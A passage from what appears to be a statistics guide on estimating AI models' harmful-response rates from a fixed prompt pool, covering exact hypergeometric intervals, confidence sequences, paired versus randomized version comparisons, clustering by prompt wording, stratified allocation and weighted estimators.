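1. For the lower limit, find the smallest M for which a count of 12 or more has a probability above 2.5 percent. With 33 harmful prompts in the pool, the probability is 2.07 percent. With 34 it is 2.63 percent, so the lower limit is 34.
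2. For the upper limit, find the largest M for which a count of 12 or fewer has a probability above 2.5 percent. With 99 harmful prompts the probability is 2.53 percent, and with 100 it is 2.26 percent, so the upper limit is 99.
3. Divide by 2,000. The interval is 1.70 to 4.95 percent.

This interval has at least 95 percent coverage for every pool. Suppose the true number is M. The lower limit exceeds M only if a count at least as high as the one observed has a probability of 2.5 percent or less under M. Such counts occur in at most 2.5 percent of samples. By the same argument, the upper limit falls below M in at most 2.5 percent of samples.

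Two other intervals are common for proportions, and both assume independent draws from an unlimited source. The Clopper-Pearson interval follows the same steps with the binomial distribution in place of the hypergeometric. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the sample rate. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate, so the interval still has a width above zero when the sample rate is zero.

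| Method | 95% interval for 12 in 400 | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correction | 1.50% to 4.50% | 2.99 |
| Wilson | 1.72% to 5.17% | 3.45 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.56% to 5.18% | 3.62 |
| Hypergeometric | 1.70% to 4.95% | 3.25 |

The normal interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't reach its stated coverage. The hypergeometric interval is narrower than Clopper-Pearson because it accounts for the evaluator having seen a fifth of the pool.

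An evaluator can shorten the exact interval a little. The standard version divides the 5 percent error equally between the two sides, which often leaves some of it unused. Bartroff and colleagues instead find, for each M, the shortest range of counts with at least 95 percent probability, and adjust these ranges so that the result is always a single interval. For a pool of 500, this reduced the total length of the intervals for all possible counts by at least 200 prompts at every sample size they tried. A sample of 100 has 101 possible counts, so each interval is only two or three prompts shorter on average.

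The shorter intervals have a drawback in safety work. For a sample of 100 with no harmful responses, Bartroff and colleagues give an upper limit of 14 harmful prompts in the pool of 500. A pool with 15 would produce such a sample 3.3 percent of the time, so the upper limit alone has an error rate above 2.5 percent. The equal split or a one-sided limit is better for someone who cares mainly about how high the harm rate could be.

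The hypergeometric distribution works only for yes-or-no outcomes. If the judge gives each response a severity score between 0 and 1, the evaluator needs a different method, and the interval will be much wider. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026) review the options in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores in that range, gives a 95 percent margin of plus or minus 6.8 points for 400 prompts. Serfling's version, which adjusts for the size of the pool, gives 6.1 points. A later bound that accounts for how much the scores vary gives about 5 points, but only if the evaluator knows their true variance and it is the same as in the 3 percent example. All of these margins are too wide to be much use for rare harm. Shekhar and Ramdas also derive a lower bound on the width of any valid interval. They construct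 an interval that comes close to this bound for very high confidence levels and scores with few possible values, though they say its direct practical use is limited.

### No harmful responses

If all 400 sampled responses are safe, the lower limit is zero, so the evaluator can put the whole 5 percent error on the upper limit. The upper limit is the largest number of harmful prompts, M, for which a sample of 400 has more than a 5 percent chance of missing them all.

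Each harmful prompt has an 80 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all M are left out is roughly 0.8 to the power M. The exact chance is 5.4 percent for 13 harmful prompts and 4.3 percent for 14, so the upper limit is 13 of 2,000, or 0.65 percent.

With the binomial distribution, the upper limit would be the rate p at which (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ equals 5 percent, or p = 0.75 percent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5 percent, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For a fixed pool, the corresponding shortcut is to divide 3 by −ln(1 − n/N), which gives the upper limit as a number of prompts. Here that is 3/0.223, or 13.4, which rounds down to 13.

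The same calculation gives the number of safe responses needed to rule out a given amount of harm. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pool of 2,000 prompts contains fewer than five harmful ones, the evaluator has to run 901 of them and find no harm. To show that it contains none, the evaluator has to run 1,900 and find no harm, because a smaller sample would miss a single harmful prompt more than 5 percent of the time.

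Choosing prompts more cleverly can't lower these numbers much without extra assumptions. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study a similar problem, in which a search tool rejects most of a set of legal documents and an auditor wants to show that it rejected few relevant ones. They treat the documents and their labels as fixed, as in a prompt pool. If the rejected pile contains N documents, none of them relevant, any valid audit that rules out m relevant ones with high probability must inspect on the order of N/m documents, even if the auditor chooses each one based on earlier results. Simple random sampling achieves this rate, up to a constant factor.

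### Normal intervals in small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, in ordinary language model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. On a real 20-question benchmark of tool use, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100 percent.

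Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works when there are thousands of questions. They don't name a size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the setting. In harm testing, the number of harmful responses matters more than the number of prompts. Only about 3 in 100 of their simulated models had a true rate below 3 percent, so their average coverage of 92.5 percent mostly reflects higher rates. A sample of 400 is fairly large by their standard, but in the table above the normal interval's coverage at that size falls to 67 percent when the pool has five harmful prompts.

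Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. They consider Clopper-Pearson valid but too wide. These remedies assume independent questions, so an evaluator with a fixed pool has to adapt them:

- The Wilson interval carries over if the evaluator replaces n with n/(1 − n/N), which is 500 in the example. The interval becomes 1.83 to 4.89 percent. Its coverage is still approximate.
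- The hypergeometric interval takes the place of Clopper-Pearson and is less wide.
- For a Bayesian interval, the evaluator puts the prior on the number of harmful prompts in the pool. With a uniform prior and 400 safe responses, the 95 percent upper limit is 13, the same as the exact one. But a Bayesian interval is only sure to reach its stated coverage on average over the prior, and Neyman's standard requires it for every pool.

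Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap does poorly in small evaluations. It can't give a useful interval when the sample contains no harmful responses, since redrawing from 400 safe responses only produces safe responses.

### Looking at results early

All of these intervals assume that the evaluator chose the sample size without looking at the results. In practice, evaluators watch the results come in and are tempted to stop when the harm rate looks low. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate, and stopping on a good result favors samples that understate it.

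Suppose 20 prompts in the pool, or 1 percent, produce harmful responses, and the evaluator will stop and announce a rate below 1 percent as soon as the exact one-sided upper limit falls below 1 percent. The evaluator could stop after about 280 prompts with no harmful response, about 430 with at most one, or about 560 with at most two. Each of these results has a probability of about 5 percent, but the probability that at least one of them happens is about 10 percent, so a false announcement is about twice as likely as the evaluator intended.

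Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, solve this by computing a new interval after each prompt. The probability that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95 percent, so the evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval is still valid.

For yes-or-no outcomes, their method uses some Bayesian arithmetic. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a working prior, which assigns a probability to every possible number M of harmful prompts in the pool. After each response, the evaluator updates these probabilities and calculates the ratio of prior to posterior for each M. The interval contains every M whose ratio is below 20, which is 1/0.05.

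At the true M, the ratio starts at 1, and because the prompts arrive in random order, its expected value after the next prompt always equals its current value. The ratio also can't go below zero, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). The evaluator therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever excluding the true M. This holds for any prior that gives every M some probability, and a bad choice only makes the intervals wider.

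With a uniform working prior, the rule reduces to keeping every M for which P_M(x), the probability of the observed count, is above 0.05/(n + 1). For 12 harmful responses in 400, this gives 21 to 136 harmful prompts, or 1.05 to 6.80 percent. The exact interval for a fixed sample size was 1.70 to 4.95 percent, so allowing the evaluator to stop at any time makes the interval about 77 percent wider. Part of the extra width comes from the uniform prior, which spreads its probability over rates up to 100 percent. A prior that averages about 5 percent (a beta-binomial with parameters 1 and 20) narrows the interval to about 1.3 to 5.9 percent. The evaluator has to choose the prior before seeing any results.

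With this method, an evaluator can stop a test early if the result is clear. In one example, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas sample from 1,000 voters, of whom 650 prefer one candidate and 350 the other. In a typical run, their method identified the majority after 123 calls to voters. If the evaluator samples the whole pool, the interval shrinks to a single point.

Later methods give narrower intervals. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives an interval for sampling without replacement that is always narrower than the prior-posterior version. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) covers scores between 0 and 1. Its method imagines a gambler who bets against each candidate value, and it excludes a value once the gambler has won enough money. An evaluator who plans only two or three looks may not need these methods, because it is also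 valid to divide the 5 percent error among the looks and compute an ordinary exact interval at each one.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Companies often want to know whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one. The simplest design is to run both versions on the same random sample of prompts. For each prompt, the difference d is the new outcome minus the old one, and can be −1, 0 or 1. Each prompt in the pool has a fixed d, so the variance of the sample average is again (1 − n/N)S²/n, with S² now calculated from the d's.

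Suppose the old version responds harmfully to 12 of the 400 prompts and the new version to 6. Five prompts get a harmful response from both versions, seven from the old version only, and one from the new version only. The difference in harm rate is −1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.63 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and added the two separate variances, the standard error would be 0.94 points.

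Pairing helps because both versions are tested on the same random sample. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how well a random subset of a benchmark can replace the whole, describes the effect for any number of models. If all the models answer the same subset, the covariance between the errors in two models' estimated scores is proportional to the covariance of their per-question scores over the full benchmark. When two models tend to fail on the same questions, the errors in their estimated scores therefore move together and largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

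Only eight prompts had different outcomes under the two versions, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. It gives a 95 percent interval of −2.7 to −0.3 points for the difference, which suggests that the new version is safer. An evaluator can instead compute two exact 97.5 percent intervals, which put the number of prompts in the pool that only the old version fails between 15 and 72, and the number that only the new version fails between 1 and 28. The chance that either interval is wrong is at most 5 percent, so with at least 95 percent confidence the difference is between −71 and +13 prompts, or −3.55 and +0.65 points. This interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show which version is safer.

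Adding up error rates like this is called a union bound, and it usually makes an interval wider than necessary. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models on money-laundering data, also uses a union bound to get intervals that hold even when a sample contains no errors. Its interval for a difference ignores the pairing, which makes it wider still. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model of the paired outcomes, after finding that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried had poor coverage in small paired comparisons. That model assumes independent questions, so its coverage for a fixed pool isn't guaranteed.

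### Giving each prompt to one version

Sometimes each prompt can go to only one version, for example because a human tester has to carry out each conversation and doesn't have time to do it twice. The evaluator can then assign the prompts at random. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts go to the old version, which responds harmfully to 30, and the other 1,000 go to the new version, which responds harmfully to 15. The difference is again −1.5 percentage points.

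Neyman worked out the variance of such a difference in 1923. In the notation of Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, it is

S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − S_τ²/N.

The first two terms are the variances of the two groups' rates without any finite population correction. S_τ² is the variance of the individual differences d across the pool. Estimating it would require seeing both outcomes for the same prompt, which this design never allows. Two pools with different values of S_τ² can produce the same results in each group.

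The missing term depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap. If the old version fails on 60 prompts in the pool and the new one on 30, the true standard error is 0.60 points when all 30 are among the 60, and 0.46 points when the two sets have no prompt in common. Overlap makes the estimate noisier because the random assignment has a larger effect on it. Moving a prompt that both versions fail from the old group to the new one removes a harmful response from the old group and adds one to the new, which changes the difference twice as much as moving a prompt that only one version fails.

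Neyman's solution was to leave out the last term. That term can only reduce the variance, so the resulting standard error, 0.66 points here, is on average too large. The 95 percent interval is −2.8 to −0.2 points. Li and Ding show that in large samples such an interval has at least its stated coverage, and exactly that coverage only if the change of version has the same effect on every prompt. For harm rates, this happens only if no response changes between safe and harmful, every response goes from safe to harmful, or every response goes from harmful to safe, so the interval is nearly always conservative.

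The evaluator can recover some of the lost precision. If the rates of two versions differ by 1.5 points, the versions must behave differently on at least 1.5 percent of the prompts, so S_τ² can't be zero. Ding and Dasgupta prove that S_τ²/N is at least |τ|(1 − |τ|)/(N − 1), where τ is the difference in rates, and subtract an estimate of this bound from the estimated variance. In the example, this reduces the standard error from 0.66 to 0.60 points. The gain is greater for larger effects. In their illustration, where 15 of 20 units respond under treatment and 5 of 20 under control, the estimated variance falls by about a third. They warn that the adjusted estimate can be too small in small samples.

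When both designs are possible, running both versions on the same prompts is usually better. With the same budget of 2,000 runs, the evaluator could draw 1,000 prompts and run each on both versions. If the new version failed only on prompts where the old version also failed, the standard error would be 0.27 points, compared with 0.60 for the split design. If the failures didn't overlap at all, the two designs would be about equally precise. Two versions of one model probably fail on many of the same prompts, so the paired design is likely to be more precise. It also lets the evaluator estimate every term of the variance.

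The split design also depends on a normal approximation, which fails when there are few harmful responses. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) gives an interval that doesn't need one. For each version, the method considers the gap between its average outcome on the prompts it received and the average it would have had on the prompts it didn't. It sets a bound that these gaps stay within for at least 95 percent of random assignments, whatever the unseen outcomes are. The interval contains every difference between the versions that is consistent with the data and with gaps no larger than the bound. It is valid for pools of any size, and the paper demonstrates it on an experiment with ten units.

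## Sampling related prompts and rare harms

The intervals so far assume that the evaluator draws prompts one at a time, each with the same chance of selection. Evaluators often have good reasons to sample differently. Families of related prompts may be cheaper to run together, and if most of the harm is in a small part of the pool, it makes sense to run more prompts from that part. Either approach works if the interval formula matches how the evaluator drew the sample.

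### Forty wordings of fifty requests

Suppose the pool of 2,000 prompts consists of 50 requests, each written in the same 40 wordings. For example, the user asks directly in one wording and says they are writing a novel in another. The harm rate is 3 percent, as before, but the 60 prompts that get harmful responses are spread unevenly across the wordings. The novel-writing wording gets a harmful response for 26 of the 50 requests. Of the other 39 wordings, 34 get one harmful response each and five get none.

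These outcomes are clearly related, but an evaluator who draws 400 single prompts at random can ignore that, because the standard error is 0.76 points regardless of which 60 prompts are harmful.

Now suppose the evaluator draws 8 of the 40 wordings at random and runs all 50 requests in each, perhaps because each wording is in a different language and needs its own grader. As before, the sample has 400 prompts, each prompt has a one in five chance of selection, and the estimate is unbiased. But the estimate varies much more, because the sample now includes either all 50 prompts in the novel wording or none of them.

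To see how much, let e be a prompt's outcome minus the pool's harm rate, and let m be the number of prompts per wording, here 50. When the evaluator draws whole wordings, the variance depends on the squared sum of the e's in each wording. That square contains m squared terms and m(m − 1) products of different prompts' e's. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the average product divided by the average square. The squared sum is then, on average, m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the average square. If prompts in the same wording had nothing in common, ρ would be about zero and only the factor m would remain. Drawing whole wordings therefore multiplies the variance by about

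1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. (For a fixed pool there is a further factor of (N − 1)/(N − m), which is only 1.025 here.)

In this pool ρ is about 0.2, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, which raises it from 0.76 to 2.5 percentage points. The 400 prompts give about as much precision as 37 prompts drawn individually.

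The interval is unreliable even with the right formula. Four times out of five, the sample of eight wordings doesn't include the novel one. It then contains at most eight harmful responses, and the wordings have such similar harm rates that the estimated standard error is tiny. Every such sample gives an interval entirely below 3 percent, so a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate only about 20 percent of the time. The design effect describes the variance correctly, but eight wordings are too few for a normal approximation when one wording accounts for almost half the harm.

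The evaluator can avoid most of this by running fewer requests in more wordings.

| How the evaluator draws 400 prompts | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 8 wordings, all 50 requests in each | 2.5 |
| 20 wordings, 20 requests in each | 1.4 |
| 400 single prompts | 0.76 |
| All 40 wordings, 10 requests in each | 0.68 |

An evaluator can also draw whole wordings by accident. Suppose the file lists prompts request by request, with the same 40 wordings in the same order for each. An evaluator who picks a random starting point and takes every fifth prompt gets the same eight wordings for every request, because 40 is a multiple of 5.

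### When to cluster

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation between outcomes within a group is the wrong test for whether to cluster standard errors, though many researchers use it. Wages are correlated within US states but also within age cohorts, so correlation alone can't explain why economists cluster by state and not by age. The same problem arises in the pool of 2,000, whose prompts resemble one another in both wording and request.

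Their rule is to cluster the standard error by the groups the researcher randomized, whether by drawing whole groups or by assigning whole groups to a treatment. If the researcher did neither, the standard error shouldn't be clustered, even if clustering would change it a great deal. So an evaluator who draws eight wordings clusters by wording, one who draws ten requests and runs them in every wording clusters by request, and one who draws single prompts doesn't cluster. An evaluator who switches a safety filter on for some wordings and off for others should also cluster by wording when estimating the filter's effect.

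Abadie and colleagues show in a simulation how much this can matter. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 groups, with a treatment effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half, and drew a random 1 percent of the units. In one sample, the ordinary standard error of the average effect was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated draws, the ordinary intervals had accurate coverage and the clustered ones were far too wide. Every sample contained units from all 100 groups, so the differences between groups added almost nothing to the error.

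The same mistake would be less severe in the prompt pool, but still serious. If the evaluator draws 400 single prompts and clusters by wording anyway, the standard error comes out at about 1.5 points, twice the correct value.

The clustered formula gives this answer because it treats the groups in the sample as a few out of a very large number. That assumption is right if the evaluator wants the harm rate over every wording that users might think of, and regards the 40 wordings in the pool as random draws from those. The novel wording is then in the pool partly by luck. Even if the evaluator runs all 2,000 prompts, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points because of the differences between wordings. With 400 single prompts the standard error is about 1.5 points, the same figure that was wrong for the pool.

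This is still a superpopulation assumption, though, because nobody drew the 40 wordings at random from a larger set. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of wording the team would never have thought of.

### Dividing the pool into strata

Running ten requests in every wording is an example of stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The estimate is the average of the strata's sample rates, weighted by the strata's sizes. If stratum h has N_h prompts, of which the evaluator runs n_h, the variance is the sum over strata of

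(N_h/N)² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h,

where S_h² is the variance of the outcomes within the stratum. Differences between strata don't appear in the formula, because every sample includes all the strata. Similar prompts therefore make an estimate less precise if the evaluator draws a few whole families, and more precise if the evaluator samples from every family.

Stratified sampling helps most when harm is concentrated. Suppose an earlier version of the model often failed on 200 of the 2,000 prompts, and the new version has a harm rate of 25 percent on those and 0.5 percent on the other 1,800. The pool then contains 59 harmful prompts, a harm rate of 2.95 percent. With proportional allocation, each stratum gets runs in proportion to its size, so the 200 prompts get 40 runs and the other 1,800 get 360.

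Neyman allocation does better by equalizing the reduction in variance from one more run across strata. That reduction is about (N_h/N)² × S_h²/n_h² in stratum h, and if it were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a run there would lower the overall variance. The reductions are equal when n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h. The standard deviations here are 0.434 and 0.071, so the products are about 87 and 127, and the 400 runs divide into 162 and 238.

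| Design | Runs on the 200 suspicious prompts | Runs on the other 1,800 | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 360 | 0.76 |
| Proportional allocation | 40 | 360 | 0.68 |
| Neyman allocation | 162 | 238 | 0.41 |
| Every suspicious prompt | 200 | 200 | 0.42 |

A simple random sample would need about 920 runs to get a standard error of 0.41 points.

Neyman allocation depends on the standard deviation in each stratum, which the evaluator has to guess before running any prompts. If the new version has fixed the old failures and both strata have a harm rate of 3 percent, running 162 and 238 prompts gives a standard error of 0.93 points, larger than that of a simple random sample of the same size. A wrong guess doesn't bias the estimate, but the evaluator needs more runs to reach the same precision.

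Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested stratified sampling by estimating the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a range of image classification benchmarks. They sorted the images into ten strata by CLIP's estimated chance of classifying each one correctly, based on its own confidence or that of a stronger model. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold on one set of everyday images and about fivefold on a set of car photographs, but didn't reduce it on a third set.

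Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because the predictions gave poor estimates of how much the outcomes varied. On one dataset, it sampled too few of the images that CLIP was most confident about, although CLIP's results on them varied considerably. Safety evaluators would make the same mistake if they hardly tested the prompts they believe are safe. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default because, for large strata, it is never worse than simple random sampling. They recommend Neyman allocation only when the predicted probabilities are well calibrated.

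The standard error of 0.41 points also makes the interval look more reliable than it is. Among 238 prompts from the large stratum, the evaluator can expect only 1.2 harmful ones. In the 28 percent of samples that contain none, the estimated variance for that stratum is zero. As a result, the nominal 95 percent normal interval covers the true harm rate only about 78 percent of the time.

An exact interval is easy to compute if the evaluator runs every suspicious prompt, because the number of harmful prompts in that stratum is then known. Suppose the evaluator finds 50 harmful prompts among the 200 suspicious ones, and one more in a sample of 200 from the 1,800 that appear safe. The hypergeometric method gives an interval of 1 to 47 harmful prompts for the larger stratum, so the interval for the total is 51 to 97, or 2.55 to 4.85 percent of the pool. The exact interval from a simple random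 sample with 12 harmful responses in 400 was 34 to 99 prompts. Stratifying raised the lower limit a lot but hardly changed the upper limit, and the upper limit usually matters more in a safety test. It depends mostly on how many of the 1,800 apparently safe prompts the evaluator has run.

### Giving each prompt its own chance

Under Neyman allocation, each suspicious prompt has an 81 percent chance of selection and each of the others has a 13 percent chance. The evaluator can go further and give every prompt its own inclusion probability, π. The plain sample average would then be biased towards the prompts with the highest chances. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each sampled outcome by its inclusion probability:

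(1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled prompts.

A prompt with a one in five chance of selection counts as five prompts. Prompt i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is yᵢ and the estimate is unbiased. If 40 of the 162 suspicious prompts and one of the other 238 are harmful, the estimated number of harmful prompts in the pool is 40/0.81 + 1/0.132, or 57. That is a harm rate of 2.85 percent, compared with an unweighted share of 10 percent in the sample.

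The simplest way to give prompts unequal chances is Poisson sampling, in which the evaluator flips a separate biased coin for each prompt. The sample size is then random. With 2,000 prompts that each have a one in five chance of selection, the expected size is 400 and the standard deviation is about 18. A Horvitz-Thompson estimate of a rate can therefore exceed 100 percent. Suppose the sample contains 420 prompts, of which 13 get harmful responses and 407 get safe ones. The estimated harm rate is 13/400, or 3.25 percent, but the estimated safe rate is 407/400, or 101.75 percent.

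A random sample size hardly affects the estimate of a rare harm rate, because few of the prompts contribute to the sum. At a harm rate of 3 percent, it raises the standard error from 0.76 to 0.77 points, but the standard error for the safe rate is 4.4 points. The Hájek estimator reduces this larger error by dividing the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by N. In the example, it gives a harm rate of 3.1 percent and a safe rate of 96.9 percent. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a guide to survey experiments, notes that the Hájek estimator is slightly biased but often has a smaller error than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which is known to vary a lot.

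Another solution is to fix the sample size. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) recommend conditional Poisson sampling. In principle, the evaluator adjusts the coins so that each prompt still has its intended chance of selection, then flips them all repeatedly until a round selects exactly 400 prompts. Skalnes and Oberst prove that in large samples this method's variance is never higher than that of ordinary Poisson sampling. But they also find that a simple random sample can beat both methods when the evaluator bases the chances on very bad predictions.

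To estimate the variance, the evaluator also needs to know the chance that each pair of prompts enters the sample together. Some designs make this chance zero for many pairs. For example, if the evaluator takes every fifth prompt, the first and second prompts on the list can never appear in the same sample. Aronow and Samii show that the usual variance estimate for a total is then off on average by the sum of the products of the two outcomes over all such pairs. Harm outcomes are never negative, so the estimated variance is either correct on average or too large.

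### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator comes from Basu's *The Circus Example* (1971), in which a circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. Three years ago an elephant called Sambo had the average weight, and the trainer says he still does. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply his weight by 50.

The circus statistician insists on random selection, so he and the owner agree to give Sambo a 99 percent chance of being drawn and to divide the remaining 1 percent equally among the other 49 elephants. They draw Sambo, and the statistician gives the unbiased estimate as Sambo's weight times 100/99. The owner asks what the estimate would have been if they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant. The statistician answers that it would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight, and he loses his job.

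The estimator is unbiased because absurdly low estimates and very rare, absurdly high ones average out to the right answer, but every possible sample gives an estimate far from the truth. The same could happen with prompts. If a harmful prompt with an inclusion probability of 1/4,900 enters the sample, it adds 245 percentage points to the estimated harm rate of a pool of 2,000.

The sampling plan is partly responsible for the bad estimate. Horvitz-Thompson works well when the inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the outcomes, but this plan made Sambo 4,851 times as likely to be weighed as Jumbo, and their weights can't differ by nearly that much. The Hájek estimator does better even with the same plan. When only one elephant is sampled, the sampling weights cancel and the estimate is 50 times that elephant's weight, which is what the owner originally proposed.

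Survey statisticians have a more general reply, which is to use what they already know. The owner has a list of old weights. The difference estimator starts from the total of the old weights and adds a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of how much the herd has changed. For a harm rate, with f as the predicted outcome for each prompt, it is

(f₁ + … + f_N)/N + (1/N) × the sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the sampled prompts.

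The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as the evaluator fixed them in advance, and it is precise if they are good. Statisticians call such methods model-assisted, because the model affects the width of the interval but its validity comes from the sampling. (The same estimator can combine a cheap judge's labels with a smaller number of expensive ones.)

The difference estimator only partly answers Basu's objection. If Jumbo has gained 100 kilograms since the last weighing and is drawn, it adds 490,000 kilograms to the estimated total. Good predictions make the errors smaller, but dividing by a tiny inclusion probability still magnifies any that remain.

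Even good predictions usually leave much of the variation in harm unexplained, because each outcome is 0 or 1. Suppose the evaluator correctly predicts a 25 percent chance of harm for each suspicious prompt and 0.5 percent for each of the others. With a simple random sample of 400, the difference estimator has a standard error of 0.68 percentage points, the same as stratified sampling with proportional allocation and no predictions. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the two methods gave similar gains when the predictions were well calibrated. An evaluator who has already drawn a simple random sample can therefore use the difference estimator to get most of the benefit of stratifying.

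### Prompts with no chance, or an unknown one

Weighting can't correct for prompts whose inclusion probability is zero. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 prompts include images that the testing software can't send. A random sample from the other 1,900 gives no information about those 100, which could add anything from 0 to 5 percentage points to the pool's harm rate. If the interval for the 1,900 runs from 1.7 to 5.0 percent, the interval for the whole pool runs from about 1.6 to 9.8 percent. The evaluator can either report that wider interval or redefine the pool as the 1,900 prompts and disclose the change.

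More often, the selection probabilities are unknown. Suppose a red team picks 50 prompts from the pool by hand and 20 of them get harmful responses. This 40 percent doesn't estimate the pool's harm rate, because nobody knows how likely the testers were to pick each prompt. Adding the 50 results to a random sample of 400 and taking the average would have the same problem.

The evaluator can still use the red team's results by treating those 50 prompts as a stratum in which every prompt has been run. They contribute exactly 20 harmful prompts to the total. A random sample from the remaining 1,950 gives an interval for the number of harmful prompts among them. That interval is valid even if the red team already knew which prompts would fail, because the evaluator samples at random from a fixed list.

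This only works if the 50 prompts were on the original list and the red team reports every prompt it ran. If the testers wrote new prompts, adding them changes the pool. If they tried 500 prompts and handed over only the 50 most alarming, the results for the other 450 are missing, although the evaluator can still sample from those prompts as part of the 1,950. Hand-picked prompts help find kinds of harm that a random sample would miss, but they don't show how common those harms are.

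### Choosing the next question from the results so far

All these designs fix the inclusion probabilities before the first run. Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), introduced in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026), updates them after every response. It estimates a language model's accuracy on a fixed bank of N questions, with design-based confidence intervals.

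The method needs a table of earlier models' results on the same bank, though the table can have gaps. It works as follows:

1. Use the table to fit a statistical model that describes each question and each language model by a short list of numbers. Together, the two lists predict the probability p̂ that the language model answers the question correctly.
2. Give every question in the bank a probability q of being next. Questions get a higher q if their results are hard to predict, or if the answer would improve the predictions for other questions. A minimum keeps each q above a set fraction of 1/N, 5 percent by default.
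3. Draw a question, run it, and record z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Calculate φ = (p̂₁ + … + p̂_N)/N + (z − p̂)/(Nq), where the last p̂ and q belong to the question just drawn.
4. Update the predictions and repeat until the budget runs out. The estimate is the average of the φ's, and the interval is that average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Each φ is a difference estimate from a single question. The question's prediction error is divided by q, the probability of drawing that question. The q's cancel when averaged over the possible draws, so φ is correct on average even if the predictions are poor. The predictions and probabilities may depend on earlier results but not on the current one.

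FAQ draws questions with replacement, so it can run the same question twice. Wu and colleagues tried excluding questions they had already run while keeping the same formulas, but the q in those formulas then no longer matched the actual probability of selection. Coverage fell well below 95 percent at moderate and large budgets, and the estimates were hardly more accurate.

The evaluation of FAQ used recorded results for about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, with the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. The two question banks had about 12,000 and 9,600 questions. With a complete history, FAQ matched the interval width of uniform sampling with a quarter to a fifth of the queries. For example, 1,500 queries on the larger bank gave the same precision as about 7,500 under uniform sampling. FAQ was about twice as efficient as the best competing method, and its coverage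 stayed within a percentage point of 95 percent.

The gain depends on how predictable the new model's answers are. On the smaller bank, it was 5.4 times for the quarter of models whose answers were easiest to predict from the history and 2.6 times for the quarter whose answers were hardest. When a bank had no history and the predictions came from a different benchmark, the gain was at most 1.3 times. Tuning the method also takes extra queries on other models, so the method is useful mainly to teams that test many models on the same bank.

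Some of the gain may come from the choice of baseline. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling selects each question independently with equal probability and divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size instead of the actual one. For a model with 50 percent accuracy, this estimate has about twice the variance of one from a simple random sample of fixed size. If they calculated the baseline's variance this way, an evaluator who already draws a fixed number of questions would gain less than fivefold.

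The guarantee also holds only in the limit, as the number of queries grows. Wu and colleagues calculated the interval given by a standard bound for finite samples, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. With 1,200 queries, the 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 157 percentage points, wider than the whole range of possible accuracies. It is this wide because a question at the minimum on q counts 20 times as much as it would under uniform sampling, and the bound has to allow for errors of that size on every draw (20 × √(2 ln 40/1,200) ≈ 1.57). They think sharper bounds may be possible but leave them to future work.

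*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers an adaptive method with a finite-sample guarantee. The method repeatedly divides the test questions into groups and draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. It used 20 to 40 percent fewer questions on real benchmarks, but the guarantee holds only for iid questions.

### Harm rates below 1 percent

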